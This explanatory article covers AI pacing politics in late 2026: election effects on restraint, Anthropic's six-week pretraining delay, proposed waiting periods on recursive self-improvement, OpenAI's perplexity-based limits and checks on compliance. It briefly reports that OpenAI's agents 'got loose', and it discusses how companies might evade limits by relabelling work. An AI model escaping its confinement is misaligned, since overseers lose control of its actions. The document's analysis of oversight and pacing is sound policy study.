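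State laws are the most likely subject of a bargain. The industry wants one national rulebook, and the September draft offered it in exchange for a federal power to block unsafe models. Supporters of restraint would have to judge whether that power was worth giving up the state laws. It would be much stronger than anything the states have passed, but only if the president appointed officials who used it. Amodei wants to avoid the choice. He argued in November that a federal law should set a minimum and leave the states free to go further in most areas, according to Lotz. Some compulsory limits would then remain possible even while Trump holds the veto, but the industry would not get the single rulebook, which is its main gain from the deal.

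Trump can't run again in 2028 and stays in office until January 2029, so a limit that he would veto has to wait more than two years. In September, Amodei was worried about what groups of AI agents might be able to do within 6 to 12 months. A limit that Trump accepted as a voluntary policy could start much sooner, but his successor could drop it on the first day. Only a law would require the next president to persuade Congress before dropping it. Candidates for 2028 will begin campaigning in 2027, so any limit will be an election issue for most of its first two years.

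### Do elections end restraint?

There are good reasons to expect that they do. The costs of a slowdown come early, and its main benefit is preventing a disaster. Suppose that slowing down cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years from 10 per cent to 8, spread evenly (these figures are invented). In the two years before a House member's next election, the cut is only 0.4 of a percentage point. In 249 cases out of 250, the slowdown would make no difference to whether voters saw a catastrophe in that time, but they would still see any jobs and investment lost.

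The record of earlier holds is kinder to restraint than this suggests.

| Election | Hold in force | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960, presidential | Nuclear testing pause | Kennedy kept it until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961 |
| 1992, presidential | Nine-month halt to nuclear tests | Clinton extended it |
| 2010, midterm | Deepwater drilling moratorium | The government lifted it three weeks before the vote |
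| 2016, presidential | Funding pause for risky virus research | Officials ended it in December 2017, after meeting the stated condition |
| 2024, presidential | Voluntary halt to nuclear tests | Trump ordered tests in October 2025, but none had taken place by late September 2026 |

Five cases are weak evidence, especially since they differ in almost every other respect. But no newly elected president in the table ended a hold as soon as he took office, and one hold lasted longer because Clinton won. The drilling moratorium fits the claim best, because its costs fell on one region, whose politicians could point to the idle rigs. A pause in AI training would have few victims this easy to identify, since the computers could keep serving customers, but a ban on new data centres would have some, including builders and towns that were counting on the tax revenue.

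The 2026 elections offer some evidence on whether voters punish politicians who want stricter AI rules, though they did not directly test how voters would react to a hold, because the government had not imposed one. Both leading candidates in the year's most expensive AI race supported safety measures, and the party less friendly to the industry won Congress. Economic growth from AI did not protect the president's party in a year when people were unhappy about prices and blamed data centres for some of them.

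Donors have probably had more effect on the White House than on voters. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, and AI executives and investors were among its largest individual donors that year. Trump then let AI companies write their own controls. But he had made AI dominance federal policy in his first week back in office, so the donors were probably rewarding a position he already held. Their donations may have made it harder for him to change that position when the polls turned against it.

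Public worry is the main check on the pressure to resume scaling, and it could fade. The people who voted against data centres mostly had practical complaints, which a company can address by paying for its own power supply or cutting its neighbours' bills. That would remove much of the local opposition without making any model safer. Fear of the models themselves has depended on a series of frightening incidents, and a year without one would weaken it, whether the companies had solved the problem or just been lucky.

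## Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's proposed limits, November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. OpenAI had paused training twice that year after its agents got loose. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment before it trained the next generation. The delay went further than the position in Anthropic's S-1 five weeks earlier, where, according to Mowshowitz's summary, the company told investors it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

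Later the same day, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Neither company proposed a general pause. Amodei again ruled one out, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### What stopped and what carried on

Anthropic delayed one pretraining run. Lifland points out that the company's research and development did not stop, so it could still look for better algorithms, run smaller experiments and give existing models more reinforcement learning. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. That would be a broader pause, but Amodei's paragraph about the delay mentions only pretraining.

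Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in the preceding months, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Most came from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow. These transfers may slow capabilities work more than the delay does, because they have no end date. But managers could reverse them one person at a time without announcing it.

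A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the following weeks on reinforcement learning. Another commenter thought that an insider would expose such a public claim if it were a cover for racing ahead. That is fairly good evidence against an outright lie, but weaker evidence against a delay that fit a gap already in the schedule. An October planning document that scheduled the training to start in November would settle the question.

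### A minimum term with no test

Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic would be abandoning the delay if it started the run before the six weeks were up, but after that it can start whenever its managers are satisfied. They announced no level of security or alignment that it must reach first, so outsiders would find it very hard to show that a January restart came too early.

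Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about 12 to 23 per cent of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese developers. The most immediate pressure to restart therefore probably comes from other American companies. That pressure may have eased because safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, as another of StanislavKrym's commenters noted.

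### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

Amodei also outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, submit it to outside tests, and admit resident evaluators, as he had proposed in September. The government could block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

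His other two principles deal with pace. In the passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from companies using models to write code that filters training data, as they have for years, to a point where models would build their own successors without any human understanding. He proposes drawing a line between the two with a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

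The remaining principle would block training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. It covers each model that "advances the frontier", Lotz reported, and applies to research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety researchers could presumably use the new model at once. Lifland estimated what each measure would achieve:

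| Measure | Median delay in Lifland's model |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |

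The 14-day wait slows progress more than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model and acts directly on the research. The company also loses more work to each wait as models improve. If a new model doubled the speed of research (the figures here are invented), waiting 14 days would lose the company 14 days of work at the old speed. If the model made research ten times faster, the same wait would lose it 126 days of such work. Managers will therefore want to drop the rule more as its effect on progress grows.

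Companies may not need to drop the rule. A company that improves its model in many small steps can argue that no single step advanced the frontier. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption.

### Shareholders, protesters and China

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. If the company was still worth about $1.5 trillion, the rise added about $105 billion, many times the revenue that a six-week delay could put at risk. Investors were probably reacting to other things too, such as weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, though some experts thought these overblown. Still, the rise is evidence against the idea that shareholders punish any restraint, however short.

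The critics whom Nolan describes wanted more restraint. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in the preceding months. These events preceded the announcement, so they may have contributed to the decision.

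Trump's objection that slowing down would endanger the lead over China is weaker against this delay, because Anthropic meant to use part of it to protect the model's weights, the settings that a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could wipe out the lead. If the lead is six months and the delay really sets progress back only three days, making such a theft about 2 percentage points less likely (3/182) would be enough to justify the delay, even to someone who cares only about the race.

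Lifland makes the opposite objection, that a domestic slowdown would be far too short. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants a pause in which the United States tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume scaling only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and even then it would go as slowly as it could without losing.

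Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by his own figures even that is usually longer than the lead over China. He therefore needs China to slow down too, either through an agreement or because it can't get enough chips. He supports both approaches and welcomed a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Lifland complains, however, that Amodei hardly mentions international coordination in the second essay. Lifland has the stronger argument on this point, unless export controls widen the lead considerably.

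In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) starts his criticism with the reason Anthropic gives for building frontier models at all. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that other companies then join both the safety race and the capabilities race, which is a poor tradeoff if Anthropic's own safety standard is "woefully inadequate", as he believes. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei partly concedes.

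But he agrees with much of the proposed law. Like Amodei, he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules for frontier models, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have complied with the law. He also agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain it.

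### Limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for every frontier developer. First, limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Second, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

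They wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind, and said that OpenAI's September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is accurate for now, since a company could endorse both principles without changing its plans. The proposal would become a real restriction if it set a numerical limit and appointed someone to check compliance.

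For the number, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next at position $i$. Over $N$ fragments, the model's loss and perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own figures in November. He proposed that each developer promise not to pass a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

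Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that loss is an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would not have restricted the large run that OpenAI held back in August. During Anthropic's delay, the company's best loss could stay flat for six weeks, which would look like a complete stop, while reinforcement learning made its existing models much more capable.

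### Why six weeks may slow progress by less

Better algorithms also shrink the effect of a delay. Suppose they triple what a developer gets from the same computers each year (an invented rate). A run that starts six weeks late can use six more weeks of improvements. Since $3^{6/52} \approx 1.14$, the late model would be about as good as one Anthropic trained in November with 14 per cent more computing power. Customers would still wait longer, but the later run would recover part of the lost progress.

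Outsiders therefore need to see a company's research as well as its largest training run to know how much it has slowed down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard that is. METR had a high level of access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible, since publishing a breakthrough would defeat the purpose of pacing, but readers can't check the conclusions without the evidence. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous even to the people who saw it.

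A company could also get round a limit by relabelling its work. An experiment that makes a model better at following instructions might count as safety research, product development or capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still slows progress when companies reframe their work. They would exempt some kinds of work and count doubtful cases as capabilities work. Counting everything as capabilities work would be simplest, but would leave no exempt computing power for safety research. Their definition is meant for limits on the computing power companies use to make models more capable. Lifland also prefers such limits to Amodei's capability thresholds.

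### What outsiders could check in January

The start date of the run is the easiest thing to check, provided Anthropic announces it. OpenAI disclosed its October restart 22 days late. Several other facts would say more about whether the delay changed anything:

- **The repairs.** Anthropic could list the security and alignment work it finished during the delay, and its resident evaluators could say whether they had tested it before the run began.
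- **The computers.** Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If the share for capabilities research in December was as high as in October, Anthropic probably just moved the work elsewhere.
- **The staff.** The transfers should still be in force, and the pretraining team should not have hired replacements.
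- **The 14-day wait.** Anthropic could publish the date it finished training each new frontier model and the date it first used that model for capabilities research, along with any exceptions.

Each check works best with a figure from before the delay for comparison. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of its three measures, so it could release another in January using the same method. The comparison would still need care, because a company's use of computing power can change for many reasons, including a rush of customers.

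A suspicious commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the new Congress also meets in January. A company that wanted to impress legislators would have a reason to extend the delay until they had settled in. If Anthropic extends it, whether its staff and computers are still on safety work in the spring will be better evidence of its intentions than the extension itself.
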